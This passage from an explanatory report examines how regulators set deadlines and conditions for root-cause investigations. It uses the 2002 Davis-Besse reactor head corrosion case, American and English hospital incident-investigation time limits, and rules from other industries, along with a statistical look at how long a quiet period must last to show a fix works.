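American nuclear plants must look for the causes of significant problems even if nobody orders them to. Criterion XVI, in Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear rules, requires a plant to identify and correct failures and defective equipment promptly. If the problem is significant, the plant must also determine the cause, act to "preclude repetition", and report the cause and the action to the right level of management. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) makes the quality programme that contains this duty a condition of every reactor's operating licence, so the NRC can penalise an owner for not investigating.

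The criterion sets no time limit for finding the cause, and the stricter duty applies only to problems that count as significant. In 1996, Davis-Besse staff reported mounds of boric acid on the reactor's head (its lid). The plant marked the report for a root-cause analysis, then downgraded it and closed it after two years and nine months without completing one.

### A hole in the reactor head

The cooling water at Davis-Besse is under a pressure of 2,155 psi and contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Metal tubes called nozzles, most of them for the control rods, pass through the reactor head. If a nozzle cracks, water escapes and boils off, leaving acid behind. Dry acid does little harm to a hot reactor head, but wet acid corrodes carbon steel.

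The plant shut down for refuelling on 16 February 2002. Inspectors found cracks in five nozzles, three of which had leaked. When a repair crew removed the lower part of one, they found a cavity beside it 6.6 inches long and four to five inches wide, according to FirstEnergy's *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002). Nuclear Engineering International reported that the head should have had 165 mm (6.5 inches) of carbon steel there. Only the stainless steel lining remained, about 0.3 inches thick. FirstEnergy calculated that the lining would have held, but the cavity had been growing unnoticed.

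The industry had badly underestimated how fast a leak could corrode the reactor head. In 1993, the owners of similar reactors estimated that a leaking nozzle might corrode 1.07 cubic inches of steel a year. A box as long and wide as the cavity and as deep as the head is thick would hold about 190 cubic inches. Even if the cavity filled only half of that box, it would have taken about 90 years to form at the estimated rate, but FirstEnergy thought the leak had lasted at least three or four years.

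### Warnings that staff explained away

The 1993 estimate was meant to be safe because inspectors would see acid on the head long before the damage became serious. They did see acid, but staff assumed it came from flanges higher up, which had leaked before. The head was also hard to check because the insulation sat about two inches above it, and staff had to look and clean through small drainage holes. Managers repeatedly put off a plan to cut larger openings.

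FirstEnergy later found several other warnings in its records:

- In November 1998, staff had to clean acid off the building's air coolers, for the first time in more than six years. They had to keep doing so.
- In 1999, rust appeared in the filters of the radiation monitors. Staff blamed a powder used in metal inspections, and a laboratory ruled it out. Staff did not look hard for another source, and they installed four extra air filters to remove the rust.
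- Staff normally changed the monitors' filters once a month, but eventually had to do it every day or two.
- In spring 2000, they found red-brown deposits that had flowed out of the drainage holes like lava. Boric acid is white, and the red indicated rusting metal.

An NRC official told Ideastream (2002) that workers had used crowbars to break deposits off the reactor head. In 2000 a fairly new engineer got the head partly cleaned. The plant closed a report on the deposits by recording that workers had removed them and seen no damage. It then restarted the reactor with acid still on the head.

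In 1998, acid dissolved two nuts on a valve in Davis-Besse's cooling system. By April 2000 the plant had completed three root-cause analyses of the problem, and in October a review concluded that the corrections had worked. But nobody applied the lesson to the reactor head, which was probably corroding at the time.

### The inspection date the NRC gave up

In August 2001, after another plant found cracks running around its nozzles, the NRC issued a bulletin about inspecting for them. FirstEnergy wanted to delay inspecting Davis-Besse until it refuelled the plant at the end of March 2002. The NRC wanted an earlier inspection and drafted an order that would have taken effect immediately, according to an index of released documents, NRC's *FOIA/PA-2002-0229* (2002). On 28 November the two sides discussed a compromise in which FirstEnergy would shut the plant down by 16 February, about six weeks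 earlier than planned. The NRC did not issue the order.

*Davis-Besse* (2003), a presentation to the NRC by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), a campaign group, criticised the agency for dropping the order. According to documents that NIRS quoted, the NRC's own staff had noted that one safety barrier was probably degraded and that the plant would not meet the regulations if inspected. The staff had also concluded that the added risk was not undue, but recognised that they could not measure it properly without the inspection that the NRC was postponing.

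*NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the process behind this decision lacked credibility. It recommended that the NRC develop better ways to spot safety problems early and write guidance on when to shut a plant down. The NRC disagreed with both recommendations.

The NRC's own task force concluded that the damage was preventable and blamed the agency as well as the owner and the industry, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. The NRC had not followed up on experience at other plants or put together what it already knew about Davis-Besse. Before the damage was discovered, the agency's safety ratings for the plant were all green, the best grade. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

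### A letter with almost no dates

On 13 March 2002 the NRC sent FirstEnergy a confirmatory action letter. As the NRC (2002) announced two days later, the company had promised to:

- keep the damaged parts as evidence and let the NRC review its plans for further inspection
- determine the root cause and promptly meet the NRC to discuss it
- check the rest of the cooling system for similar damage
- get the NRC's approval before repairing the head
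- get the NRC's approval before restarting the reactor, at a meeting about the cause, the extent of the damage and the corrective actions

Only one of these commitments had a calendar deadline. FirstEnergy had 15 days to submit a schedule for finishing its assessment of how dangerous the damage had been. It would discuss the root cause once it had "reasonable confidence" in its answer (NRC, 2004).

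FirstEnergy submitted its root-cause report on 18 April, 36 days after the letter. Someone from another of its plants led the investigation, and outside specialists in corrosion and metals advised the team. The team concluded that a nozzle had cracked under stress in hot water and that the leaking acid had corroded the head. They called this a probable cause because they doubted that enough evidence survived to prove it.

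The team also saw that the cracks could not fully explain the cavity, because other plants had cracked nozzles but no cavities. Davis-Besse had let the leak continue for years. The report therefore also named the plant's programmes for controlling acid and inspecting equipment, and how staff had carried them out, as a root cause. The contributing factors included managers not knowing how much acid was on the head or what it meant.

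The report was serious work, but it did not go far into why managers knew so little. The team noted that managers had been busy with other jobs during refuelling, and left a fuller answer to a group of industry experts who would review the matter before restart. The report did not amount to an improvement plan either. It assigned most corrective actions to a department or job title and required some before restart, but gave no calendar dates. FirstEnergy's covering letter listed its commitments to the NRC as "None".

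### Why nobody recognised the danger

On 7 May, FirstEnergy told the NRC that inadequate inspection had prevented early detection of the leak, according to its *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (2002). This did not explain why a plant with written inspection procedures had not inspected properly. Like the company, the NRC's inspectors had blamed managers for running the plant's programmes badly without establishing why the managers had done so.

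The NRC set up an oversight panel for the plant and made the adequacy of the root-cause determination the first item on its restart checklist. The April report was not enough to close that item. In August, FirstEnergy presented a second investigation, which it summarised in *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002). The team conducted more than 120 interviews and reviewed about 700 documents covering over 20 years.

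It concluded that from the mid-1990s managers had put production first and done the minimum that regulations required. Staff had come to assume a problem was not serious unless someone proved it was. The team found several reasons for this: senior managers' bonuses rewarded production more than safety, managers rarely entered the reactor building, and in the 22 problem reports the team examined, staff had underestimated the danger and dealt with symptoms instead of causes.

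The second investigation also led to a different conclusion about what needed fixing. In April the company had blamed both the programmes and the way staff carried them out, and had proposed rewriting parts of the procedures, for example by changing "should" to "shall" in places. The August team found that the existing programmes would have prevented the serious damage if staff had followed them. Better wording might have helped a little, but staff who had ignored the old procedure could ignore a new one.

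The team connected "production before safety" to bonuses, inspections and particular reports, all of which an outsider can check. That makes the phrase more useful than the Japanese airlines' vague talk of safety culture. However, FirstEnergy had already replaced senior managers at the plant, so it was relatively easy for the company to blame the old ones. Ideastream reported that a leaked confidential report by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, reached a similar conclusion and warned that other plants might have the same problem.

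### What makes an analysis good enough

The NRC (2004) inspected the plant's management in three phases. It checked that FirstEnergy had done an appropriate root-cause analysis, then that the company had put suitable corrections in place, and finally whether they were working. Four more specific questions show where the April report fell short:

| Question | April 2002 report | Later work |
|---|---|---|
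| Does the explanation fit all the evidence? | Mostly; it was unsure why other plants with leaks had no cavity | A revised technical report in September 2002 |
| Why did people miss earlier chances? | It listed the missed signs and some immediate reasons | The August report traced them to management priorities and bonuses |
| Does the same cause exist elsewhere? | It planned a thorough search for acid damage, but for management it mostly described reorganisations | Separate reviews of engineering, corporate management and the safety review board |
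| Can anyone test the correction? | Mostly training and reviews, with few measures of success | A pressure test, staff surveys and NRC inspections |

The April team had two plausible but uncertain explanations for why the corrosion at Davis-Besse was worse than at similar plants. Its cracks extended 1.1 to 1.2 inches above the weld, compared with less than an inch elsewhere, which may have let out more water. Old deposits on the head may also have trapped moisture. The NRC says it was still corresponding with FirstEnergy about the technical analysis on 11 March 2004, three days after approving the restart. FirstEnergy had replaced the head by then, so the plant could run safely without a complete account of how the old one had corroded.

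The NRC was less willing to leave the management question open, because a new reactor head would not stop managers from overlooking the next problem. Inspectors needed to know whether the same carelessness had affected other equipment. The NRC's slides from February 2004 list engineering problems with the emergency pumps, the emergency sump and coatings inside the reactor building. They also report that inspectors found weaknesses in how FirstEnergy resolved design problems (NRC). A search limited to acid damage could have missed these problems.

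A repaired cooling system is easier to test than a change in staff attitudes. FirstEnergy ran the system at normal operating pressure in September 2003, which could reveal leaks. The NRC relied partly on surveys to assess attitudes, and in February 2004 it could not close a checklist item because staff had given worse answers than before (NRC). The worse answers may mean that staff had become less confident in management, or more willing to criticise it. The survey was still useful because it could produce results that the company didn't want.

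### Two years to restart

FirstEnergy first expected a delay of 60 to 90 days, then hoped to restart in April 2003, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Meanwhile it kept sending analyses, including a January 2003 package of more than 1,000 pages on the adequacy of its root-cause work, going by the index from the NRC (2003). The NRC closed the letter's root-cause condition on 19 September 2003, 17 months after the first report.

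FirstEnergy formally asked to restart the plant in November, but had operational problems in late December and changed managers again in January. The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004, ten days after its letter about the survey, and attached a binding order (NRC, *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, 2004). Over the next five years, the NRC reviewed 20 assessments of the plant by outside organisations, and in 2009 it was satisfied that FirstEnergy had dealt with the organisational problems (NRC).

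The NRC fined FirstEnergy only after the reactor restarted, and a criminal case over what the company had told the agency in 2001 also came after the restart. FirstEnergy may have expected penalties, but it had a more immediate reason to satisfy the NRC, which was that its reactor earned nothing while shut down.

### "No restart until" and "by this date"

In November 2001 the reactor was running, and the NRC could have enforced its deadline only by shutting the plant down before it had evidence of the damage. It compromised instead. Less than four months later, the reactor was already shut down with a hole in its vessel head. The NRC was then in a much stronger position, because it only had to withhold approval to keep the plant from restarting.

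A condition on restart makes the company bear the cost of delay, so a quick but poor answer is less attractive. FirstEnergy produced its first report in only 36 days without a deadline, but gained little from that speed because the report left questions open. If the NRC had asked for a root-cause report within 60 days, with no condition on restart, FirstEnergy could have met the deadline and the NRC would have had to find another way to make it keep investigating. A condition also gives the company a reason to tell the regulator whatever seems most likely to win approval, including that its culture was at fault, so the NRC had to check whether the plant had actually changed.

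The regulator comes under pressure too, because every extra month of shutdown is expensive and visible, and other officials may worry about energy supply. US energy undersecretary Robert Card said his department had worried that serious corrosion could shut some reactors for more than a year. If half the nuclear fleet closed for six months, he said, the country would need nearly twice as much natural gas, which was impossible (Nuclear Engineering International). A regulator facing a shutdown on that scale would find it much harder to wait for a good explanation than the NRC did with one plant.

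A company also needs some protection from a regulator that keeps adding conditions. The NRC issued its restart checklist five months after the letter and revised it in October 2002. FirstEnergy could reasonably have wanted the full list at the start, but in March 2002 nobody knew enough about the management failures to write it. The NRC could have committed to dates for reviewing each report, which would have limited its own delays without forcing it to accept a weak analysis.

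## Hospitals: what fixed time limits did to investigations

The NRC had only one shut reactor to consider at Davis-Besse, so it could keep asking FirstEnergy for a better explanation. Serious mistakes are too common in hospitals for any regulator to follow up each one that way, and hospitals have to stay open while they investigate. The main American accreditor therefore sets a standard limit of 45 business days for analysing a serious event. The English health service, the NHS, expected an analysis within 60 working days until 2020. Researchers have examined hundreds of hospital analyses and found few strong remedies and a lot of training and policy writing. There is much less evidence that the time limits were the reason.

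### Forty-five business days in the United States

The Joint Commission is a private organisation that accredits American hospitals and other healthcare providers. In 1996 it adopted a policy on sentinel events, its term for failures that lead to a patient's death, permanent harm or severe harm. The home care edition of its *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) gives an organisation 45 business days (nine weeks) from learning of an event to complete an analysis and a corrective action plan. Organisations must do this for every sentinel event, but reporting one to the Joint Commission is voluntary.

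When an organisation does report an event, the Joint Commission's specialists judge whether the analysis is thorough and credible and whether the plan is acceptable. If not, the organisation gets another 15 business days. A second failure, or submitting the analysis more than 45 days late, can affect its accreditation. The event does not count against it. Like NHTSA with Takata, the Joint Commission does not punish an organisation merely for failing to find a cause. An organisation can conclude, after a proper analysis, that there was nothing to improve.

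The plan has to give a date for each action and the job title of the person responsible, which FirstEnergy's first report on Davis-Besse did not do consistently. It must also explain how the organisation will check that each action works, and when it will try something else. After the Joint Commission accepts a plan, it assigns follow-up, which often requires the organisation to track a numerical measure of success for at least four months.

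Relias Media's *JCAHO sentinel events policy revamped again* describes the rules of the late 1990s, when a hospital that reported an event within five days got 45 days to analyse it, and one that did not report it risked being put on a public watch list. These rules gave hospitals a reason to report promptly, but the 45-day limit had little to do with how long a good analysis takes.

### Sixty working days in England

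NHS England's *Serious Incident Framework* (2015) set a timetable for trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals and many other services:

- two working days to report a serious incident to the commissioner, the body that paid for the care
- three working days to complete an initial review
- 60 working days, or 12 weeks, from the report to finish an internal investigation
- 20 calendar days for the commissioner to review the result

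Independent investigations had six months, but the 60-day limit covered both a short inquiry by a few local staff and a full investigation by a team of specialists. NHS England's *Serious Incident Framework 2015/16 FAQs* (2015) says the single limit was set so that commissioners could monitor progress more consistently and families would know when to expect a report.

The framework asked trusts to identify root causes "where it is possible to do so", so a trust could finish on time without finding one. A late report was harder to hide than a failure to find a root cause, because commissioners and the national inspectorate, the Care Quality Commission, paid attention to how many reports were overdue.

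### A scale for corrective actions

Suppose a nurse connects a drug meant for a patient's spine to a tube that leads into a vein. The hospital could remind staff to read the label, or it could buy connectors that don't fit the wrong tube. The connectors work even when a nurse is tired, while the reminder works only if every nurse remembers it on every shift, including nurses who join next year.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, ranks corrective actions on this basis:

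| Strength | Typical actions | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Redesigned equipment or buildings, physical barriers to a mistake, simpler processes | Connectors that fit only the right tube |
| Intermediate | Checklists, software changes, more staff, fewer distractions | A checklist to complete before connecting the drug |
| Weaker | Training, new policies, warnings, double checks | A reminder to read the label |

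The Joint Commission recommends this scale and requires at least one stronger or intermediate action in each plan. Among the earlier cases from other industries, JR East's mechanical lock on its couplers was a stronger action on this scale, and changing "should" to "shall" in the Davis-Besse procedures was a weaker one.

The scale ranks how reliably an action works if the hospital has understood the problem, but it doesn't show whether the hospital has understood it. JR East's first response, disconnecting a switch, was also a physical change, but it probably dealt with the wrong part. A regulator that counted strong actions would still have credited the company for it.

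### What hospital analyses recommend

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) reviewed 302 analyses from eight years at a large American academic hospital. The teams had proposed solutions in only 106 of them. Of the 731 solutions, 20% were training, 19.6% changed a process and 15.2% reinforced an existing policy. The same types of event kept happening despite repeated analyses.

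That last finding is worrying, but it is weak evidence that the analyses achieved nothing. Some types of event will recur in any large hospital, and nobody knows how often they would have happened without the analyses. The study also covered only one institution.

*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert et al., 2018) covers a broader sample, all 227 analyses of sentinel events in the public health system of Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. An expert graded the 1,137 recommendations on the Veterans Affairs scale. Only 8% were strong, while 44% were medium and 48% weak.

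The share of recommendations that were strong could make the analyses look worse than they were, because a hospital may need only one strong action per incident. But 165 of the 227 analyses contained no strong recommendation. Most of these would still have met the Joint Commission's rule, which requires one action of at least medium strength. Only the 31 analyses with nothing but weak recommendations would have failed, and the other 196 would have passed.

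Neither study measured whether the recommended actions made patients safer. The researchers inferred how well an action would work from its type. This is reasonable, since a reminder is easier to forget than a physical barrier, but a training course that addresses the cause of an incident could still prevent more harm than an equipment redesign that doesn't.

In *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), Peerally and colleagues offer several explanations for the poor results. The name encourages people to look for a single root cause when most incidents have several. Hospital staff often investigate without the expertise of professional accident investigators, and local politics can shape what they write. They also tend to study one incident at a time, so a hospital may miss a pattern across incidents or a lesson from another hospital. The article draws on experience and earlier research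 and does not measure how much each problem matters. Most of these problems would remain even if a hospital had a year to investigate.

### Was the deadline to blame?

Kellogg and Hibbert show what hospitals recommend after a root-cause analysis. They did not compare similar investigations with and without a time limit, so their results don't show what the same hospitals would have recommended with more time.

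The American and English limits required hospitals only to finish the analysis and plan the corrections by the deadline. A hospital can arrange training in a few weeks, while new equipment may take a year, but a team could meet the deadline with a plan for either. It therefore seems more likely that teams chose training, a weak action, because they had the authority to order it and didn't have the budget for new equipment than because the limit was short.

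The best evidence on the limit itself comes from interviews with 49 staff at six English trusts, which Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues conducted between July 2023 and April 2024 for *Closing investigations* (2025). Staff said managers asked how many investigations were open, closed or overdue, and wanted to see them marked green for complete. A member of one patient safety team said "We've got to get it done" and doubted that the process had meant much to families.

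As with the ANA group's 90-day plans, a manager can count finished reports every month, but it takes an expert to judge whether they are good. If the inspectorate asks how many reports are finished, staff will work on finishing more.

The interviews have some limits as evidence. The six trusts had volunteered for a wider research programme, and the researchers interviewed staff but not patients. The interviewees were also recalling a national time limit that had ended about three years earlier. NHS England stopped requiring investigations to be completed within 60 working days at the start of the pandemic and never reinstated the requirement, according to its *Serious Incident framework* page. Some trusts or commissioners may have kept using the limit.

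That change could have allowed a useful comparison, because the rest of the 2015 framework stayed in force until trusts moved to a new system. Researchers could grade reports from before and after 2020. They would have to allow for the pandemic, which also took staff away from investigations, but the grades would still be more direct evidence than staff recollections.

### Too many investigations

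Staff in the interview study complained about the number of investigations as well as the deadline. One trust had to write 44 reports on serious pressure ulcers in a year, and the same five or six contributing factors kept appearing in them. Many investigators had another full-time job in the hospital, and some had no training in investigation.

The workload may explain more than the time limit does. A 2018 NHS consultation gave the example of four full-time investigators completing 20 investigations a year, or five each. At that rate, the 44 pressure ulcer reports would have needed almost nine full-time investigators. Many of those reports could presumably have been shorter than a full investigation, but the trust also had many other incidents.

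A later deadline doesn't help much with this kind of overload. If 44 cases arrive every year and the team has time to investigate 20 properly, doubling the time limit makes the queue longer without adding hours per case. The team has to get more people or take on fewer cases.

Extra time helps when investigators are waiting for someone else. NHS Improvement's *The future of NHS patient safety investigation* (2018), which reports the consultation's results, found that 60 days was often too short when an incident involved several departments or organisations. Some trusts avoided joint investigations because working with another organisation made them more likely to miss the deadline. Some bereaved families also needed longer before they felt able to contribute. In both cases, the limit could exclude evidence that the hospital could not have obtained in time by working harder.

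The consultation received more than 400 responses, about 300 of them from healthcare providers or the bodies that pay for and oversee care. Many of these respondents had a personal interest in a more relaxed deadline. Among the options for giving investigators enough time, the two most popular were letting investigators set the date with the family and keeping 60 days as a recommendation without judging trusts by it. The least popular was keeping the 60-day deadline and reducing the number of investigations.

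### What replaced the 60 days

NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, published in August 2022, removed the separate category of serious incidents and the rule that each one needed an investigation. NHS England expected trusts to move to the new system by autumn 2023. Some cases still require an investigation, including deaths more likely than not due to problems in care. But if a trust already understands a type of incident and is checking that its improvements work, it can record another case and support the people affected without investigating again. The trust with 44 pressure ulcer reports could now use more of the time it spent on investigations to prevent pressure ulcers.

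Trusts can also use quicker methods than a full investigation. Staff can gather at the scene straight after an incident to work out what happened, or hold a structured discussion comparing what they expected with what occurred. The framework favours methods that look for several contributing factors over those that assume a single cause. The bodies that replaced commissioners no longer have to approve each report.

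NHS England kept some time limits. Its *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) tells trusts to start as soon as possible and usually finish within one to three months. For a full investigation, the trust should agree a date with the people affected, if they want to help set it. Investigations should take longer than six months only in exceptional circumstances, but the guide warns that six months "must not become a new default target".

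The usual range is now one to three months, and its upper end is only a few days longer than the old 12 weeks. The main differences are that trusts can choose to investigate fewer cases and can change the deadline for a difficult one. If a trust often runs late, it should review how it conducts investigations. If another organisation doesn't provide information in time, the trust should finish with what it has and reopen the investigation if important information turns up later. That seems better than waiting indefinitely or presenting an incomplete answer as final.

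It is too early to know whether the new system works better. According to NHS England, seventeen organisations tried an early version, and an independent evaluation found widespread support for it. England's health safety investigation body, HSSIB, later found that staff welcomed the change but trusts needed more resources and support to apply it consistently (Clinical Services Journal, *Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift under patient safety incident investigation*). Staff approval matters because they have to do the work, but it doesn't show that hospitals now choose stronger actions or harm fewer patients. The study by Mesinioti and colleagues is part of a larger evaluation that started in May 2022, but its interviews were about the old system.

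### Why keep a date at all?

The people who criticised the 60-day limit in 2018 generally still wanted investigations to have dates. They worried that without them, investigators would start late and let cases drag on. Some remembered a time when hundreds of investigations were still open many months or years after the incident. NHS Improvement also heard that some staff had waited years to learn what an investigation had found and whether anyone blamed them.

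Delay can also harm other patients. A hospital may not fix a problem until investigators describe it, and if the report is very late, someone may have to check whether its recommendations still make sense. The 2015 framework's instruction that teams share urgent lessons before they finished investigating dealt with part of this problem.

Memories fade as well, but this is mainly a reason to begin quickly. A hospital can collect staff accounts, notes and equipment in the first few days and still take four months to analyse them. With a deadline 12 weeks away, a busy team can still leave its first interview until week ten.

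Families may need only a date they helped to choose and regular updates on progress. Family representatives told the consultation that they cared more about a good investigation than about meeting the 60-day limit, as long as the hospital kept them informed and involved.

The case for a firm final deadline is strongest where investigators would otherwise let the work drag on. Even then, the regulator has to read the reports, because a hospital can always close a case on time by just recommending more training.

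### Fixed limits in other industries

General rules in other industries also set deadlines for explaining accidents, and they usually allow some flexibility in difficult cases. EU Regulation 376/2014 covers aviation occurrences, including near misses. California's refinery safety rule has required root-cause analysis of major incidents since 2017. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a similar requirement for chemical plants that have certain kinds of accidents.

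| Rule | Time limit | Room for difficult cases | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 376/2014, where an aviation company finds an actual or potential safety risk | Preliminary results within 30 days of the occurrence being reported; final results within three months | The three-month limit applies "in principle" | In force |
| California's refinery safety rule | Start within 48 hours; report within 90 calendar days | A status report at 90 days and every 30 days after that, if the team explains why it needs more time | In force |
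| EPA's 2024 chemical accident rule | Report, including root causes, within 12 months | The regulator can approve an extension in writing | Adopted with a compliance date of 10 May 2027; EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the rule |

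## Why some incidents stay unexplained, and what a deadline changes

California's refinery rule allows extra time for difficult investigations, and the time investigators need varies widely. FirstEnergy had a probable technical cause for the hole at Davis-Besse 36 days after the NRC's letter. Researchers explained Takata's airbag ruptures more than seven years after the first recall, and nobody found out why the Boeing 787's battery cells short-circuited. The table compares the cases on the six features used earlier for ANA.

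| Case | Trigger | Interim restriction | Date | Standard of proof | Reviewer | Default consequence | Cause found, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANA, 2026 | Two maintenance violations after an earlier warning | None | 31 days | "Thorough" analysis, no test | Ministry | Nothing specific | In general terms only |
| Keystone, North Dakota, 2025 | Finding of hazard after a rupture | Shutdown, then lower pressure | 90 days | Laboratory tests and root-cause analysis | PHMSA | Pressure limit stays | Mostly; after 157 days |
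| Takata, 2015 | Ruptures and alleged violations | Limits on new production; old inflators stay in cars | End of 2018 and end of 2019 | A credible root cause, or proof of safety | NHTSA | NHTSA may order a recall | Yes; May 2016 |
| Washington Metro, 2021 | Derailment, then more bad wheels | 748 cars withdrawn | None | Inspection plan backed by data | Safety commission | Cars stay out of service | Loose wheel fit; final report after 26 months |
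| JR East, 2025 | Second uncoupling | No coupled running, then a lock | None | Cause, and a check of the first stopgap | Ministry | None stated | Probably; after nearly nine months |
| Boeing 787, 2013 | Two battery failures | Aircraft grounded | None | Tests of the redesigned battery and enclosure | FAA | Aircraft stay grounded | Not for the short circuits |
| Boeing factories, 2024 | Missing door plug bolts | Production limit | 90 days, for a plan | Six production measures | FAA | Limit stays | Poor training and oversight; after 17 months |
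| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Hole in the reactor head | Reactor shut | None for the cause | "Reasonable confidence", then NRC review | NRC | No restart | Technical cause after 36 days, management causes after five months |
| US hospitals | Death or serious harm | None as a rule | 45 business days | "Thorough and credible" | Joint Commission, if told | More time, then risk to accreditation | Varies |
| English hospitals, to 2020 | Serious incident | None as a rule | 60 working days | Root causes where possible | Commissioner | Pressure over late reports | Varies |

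The deadlines did not determine when anyone found a cause. South Bow's analysis for Keystone came 67 days after the standard 90-day deadline, while FirstEnergy produced its first report quickly without a deadline. But these are only a few well-documented cases, and each regulator chose its terms to suit the problem, so the table can't show what would have happened at Metro with a deadline or at Keystone without one. The obstacles that stopped the investigators are more informative.

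### Lost evidence, hidden faults and combined causes

A battery fire destroys much of the evidence of how it started, as investigators of the 787 fire at Boston found. At Davis-Besse, workers had broken deposits off the reactor head for years before anyone knew that the deposits were evidence. People also alter evidence deliberately, as the ANA mechanic did when he wrote a false maintenance record.

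Steel preserves evidence better. When the NTSB took apart the wheelset that derailed in Washington, its laboratory found rust on the parts of the axle that the wheels had left bare, and worn bands where surfaces had rubbed together in tiny movements. These marks helped show how the wheels had moved, but not when, so the NTSB could not tell whether mechanics had missed the movement 75 days earlier.

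An early deadline can protect the evidence that survives an incident, though no deadline can recover evidence that has melted. It is most useful a few days after the incident, long before anyone can explain what happened. PHMSA took this approach at Keystone, where an independent metallurgist was present five days after the rupture and a record was kept of everyone who had custody of the pipe.

A part can also survive an incident and show no fault when tested. JR East tested the panel that had probably uncoupled its trains, found nothing wrong and put it back into service. A company with a report due in 30 days may be tempted to stop investigating after one good test result. The regulator can't make an intermittent fault appear by a certain date, but it can require the company to leave the suspect part off the trains and keep testing it.

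Explaining an incident is even harder when several causes act together. Metro's wheels seem to have come loose only when a weak grip on the axle combined with strong sideways forces from the track. In April 2023, the commission already had a plan for the cars but was still following up other likely factors, according to Mass Transit's *WMATA final phase of 7000 fleet’s Return to Service Plan*. These included restraining rails, which guide wheels through curves, and frogs, the parts of a switch where two rails cross.

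An investigator who examines such factors one at a time may rule out all of them. The track at the derailment sites met Metro's standards, and most wheels with a loose fit never moved. Testing combinations takes longer, because even five factors, each present or absent, give 32. A company with a fixed date for naming "the" cause has a reason to stop at the first factor that looks bad enough to be the cause. Metro has since set up a group to monitor track and railcar trends together, and the WMSC lists this group among the measures Metro must keep.

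### How long a quiet period has to be

Companies often make a change, see no further incidents and conclude that they have found the cause. Whether this is good evidence depends on how often incidents happened before. Suppose they came at random, on average once every *m* days. If the fix is useless, the probability of seeing none in the next *t* days is

P(no incident) = e^(−*t*/*m*)

If incidents happen once every 30 days on average, the chance of one on any given day is about 1 in 30, and the chance of 30 days without one is (29/30)^30, or about 36%. The formula, which allows incidents at any moment and not just once a day, gives e^(−1), or about 37%. So more than a third of useless fixes would look successful after a month.

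To bring that chance down to 5%, *t* has to be *m* × ln 20, which is almost exactly three times the average gap. That makes 90 days for monthly incidents and three years for yearly ones:

| Average gap between incidents | Chance of 30 quiet days with a useless fix | Chance of 90 quiet days | Quiet time needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 37% | 5% | 90 days |
| One year | 92% | 78% | 3 years |
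| 2.5 years, roughly Keystone's record | 97% | 91% | 7.5 years |

A deadline 30 days after the fix is therefore too soon to show that the fix works, if the only evidence is that nothing has happened since. After JR East's first stopgap, 168 days passed without another separation, so a regulator that checked after three months would have found no failures.

The probability that the fix is useless also depends on how convincing it was to begin with, so it is not the same as these percentages. Suppose an engineer thinks a fix is equally likely to be perfect or useless. If incidents used to happen monthly, 30 days without one reduce the chance that the fix is useless from 50% to 27%, and 90 days reduce it to just under 5%. If incidents used to happen yearly, 30 days without one reduce it only from 50% to 48%.

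Many fixes work only partly, and discovering this takes even longer. If a change halves the rate of an incident that had been happening about once a month, there is still a 22% chance of 90 days without one. The company could easily believe it had removed the cause when it had only made the incident rarer.

The formula also assumes that the underlying rate stays the same. Takata's propellant took years to degrade, so new inflators could go a long time without a rupture and then start to fail. All three of the 787's battery failures came in January. That may be a coincidence, but if cold contributed, a summer without failures would have been weak evidence that the batteries were safe.

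A company can avoid the wait by causing failures on purpose. Boeing forced battery cells to fail in a laboratory, and a pipeline operator can do much the same to cracks with a hydrostatic test. A company can also count near misses, which are usually more common than accidents. Metro had found 18 wheelsets outside the limit in the first 285 days of 2021, or about one every 16 days. If inspections had caught every wheel as soon as it moved, about 47 days without a new one would have been enough to rule out a useless fix at the 5% level. But mechanics inspected each car only every 90 days, so they would have needed up to another 90 days to find the last wheels that had moved. That would still have been far quicker than waiting for derailments.

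Near misses work as a substitute only if they have the same cause as the accident and people look for them reliably. Metro's gauges had missed some wheels, so a count from those gauges could have fallen to zero while wheels were still moving.

### When explaining the failure costs money

The NTSB did not assign responsibility to either Metro or Kawasaki. In January 2024, after the NTSB had published its report, Metro said that Kawasaki should pay the whole cost of fixing the wheels. Kawasaki replied that it had built the cars to Metro's specifications and blamed Metro's mismanagement, WTOP reported. Metro had earlier estimated that re-pressing every wheel would cost $55 million. The two eventually settled out of court, and both still denied responsibility, according to METRO Magazine.

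Metro and Kawasaki each had some of the evidence. Metro had its inspection records and the 2015 study of its older cars, and Kawasaki had engineers who knew the design and met Metro's railcar staff every week. WMSC's *W-0256 Derailments on Blue Line* (2024) records that Kawasaki and ORX, which made the wheelsets, were both parties to the NTSB's investigation. A root-cause order with a deadline, by contrast, binds one organisation, which can comply by blaming a supplier that has no duty to answer. If the regulator has power over both companies, it would do better to set an early date for them to exchange test data and design records. They can meet that date even if they never agree on who should pay.

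Fear of liability has a similar effect inside a company. The owner of Keystone faced a federal complaint over the Kansas spill, and FirstEnergy faced a criminal case over what it had told the NRC. Engineers who expect legal action may write less, and lawyers may edit what they write. A deadline doesn't remove the fear and could increase it, because the company must commit to a written explanation before it knows how much it may owe. Limits on how prosecutors and opponents in court can use the analysis would help more, though they could also protect a company that deserves punishment.

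A deadline can still force a company to release embarrassing facts, as the consent order did with Takata's public account of its airbag failures.

A company has less reason to find the cause of an incident if it can keep earning money while the cause is unknown. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant kept generating electricity through the winter of 2001 because the NRC could not yet show how dangerous its reactor was, and suspect airbags stayed in use during Takata's long dispute with NHTSA. A deadline alone changes this only if missing it is expensive, whereas an interim restriction costs the company money from the first day.

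### How an anomaly becomes normal

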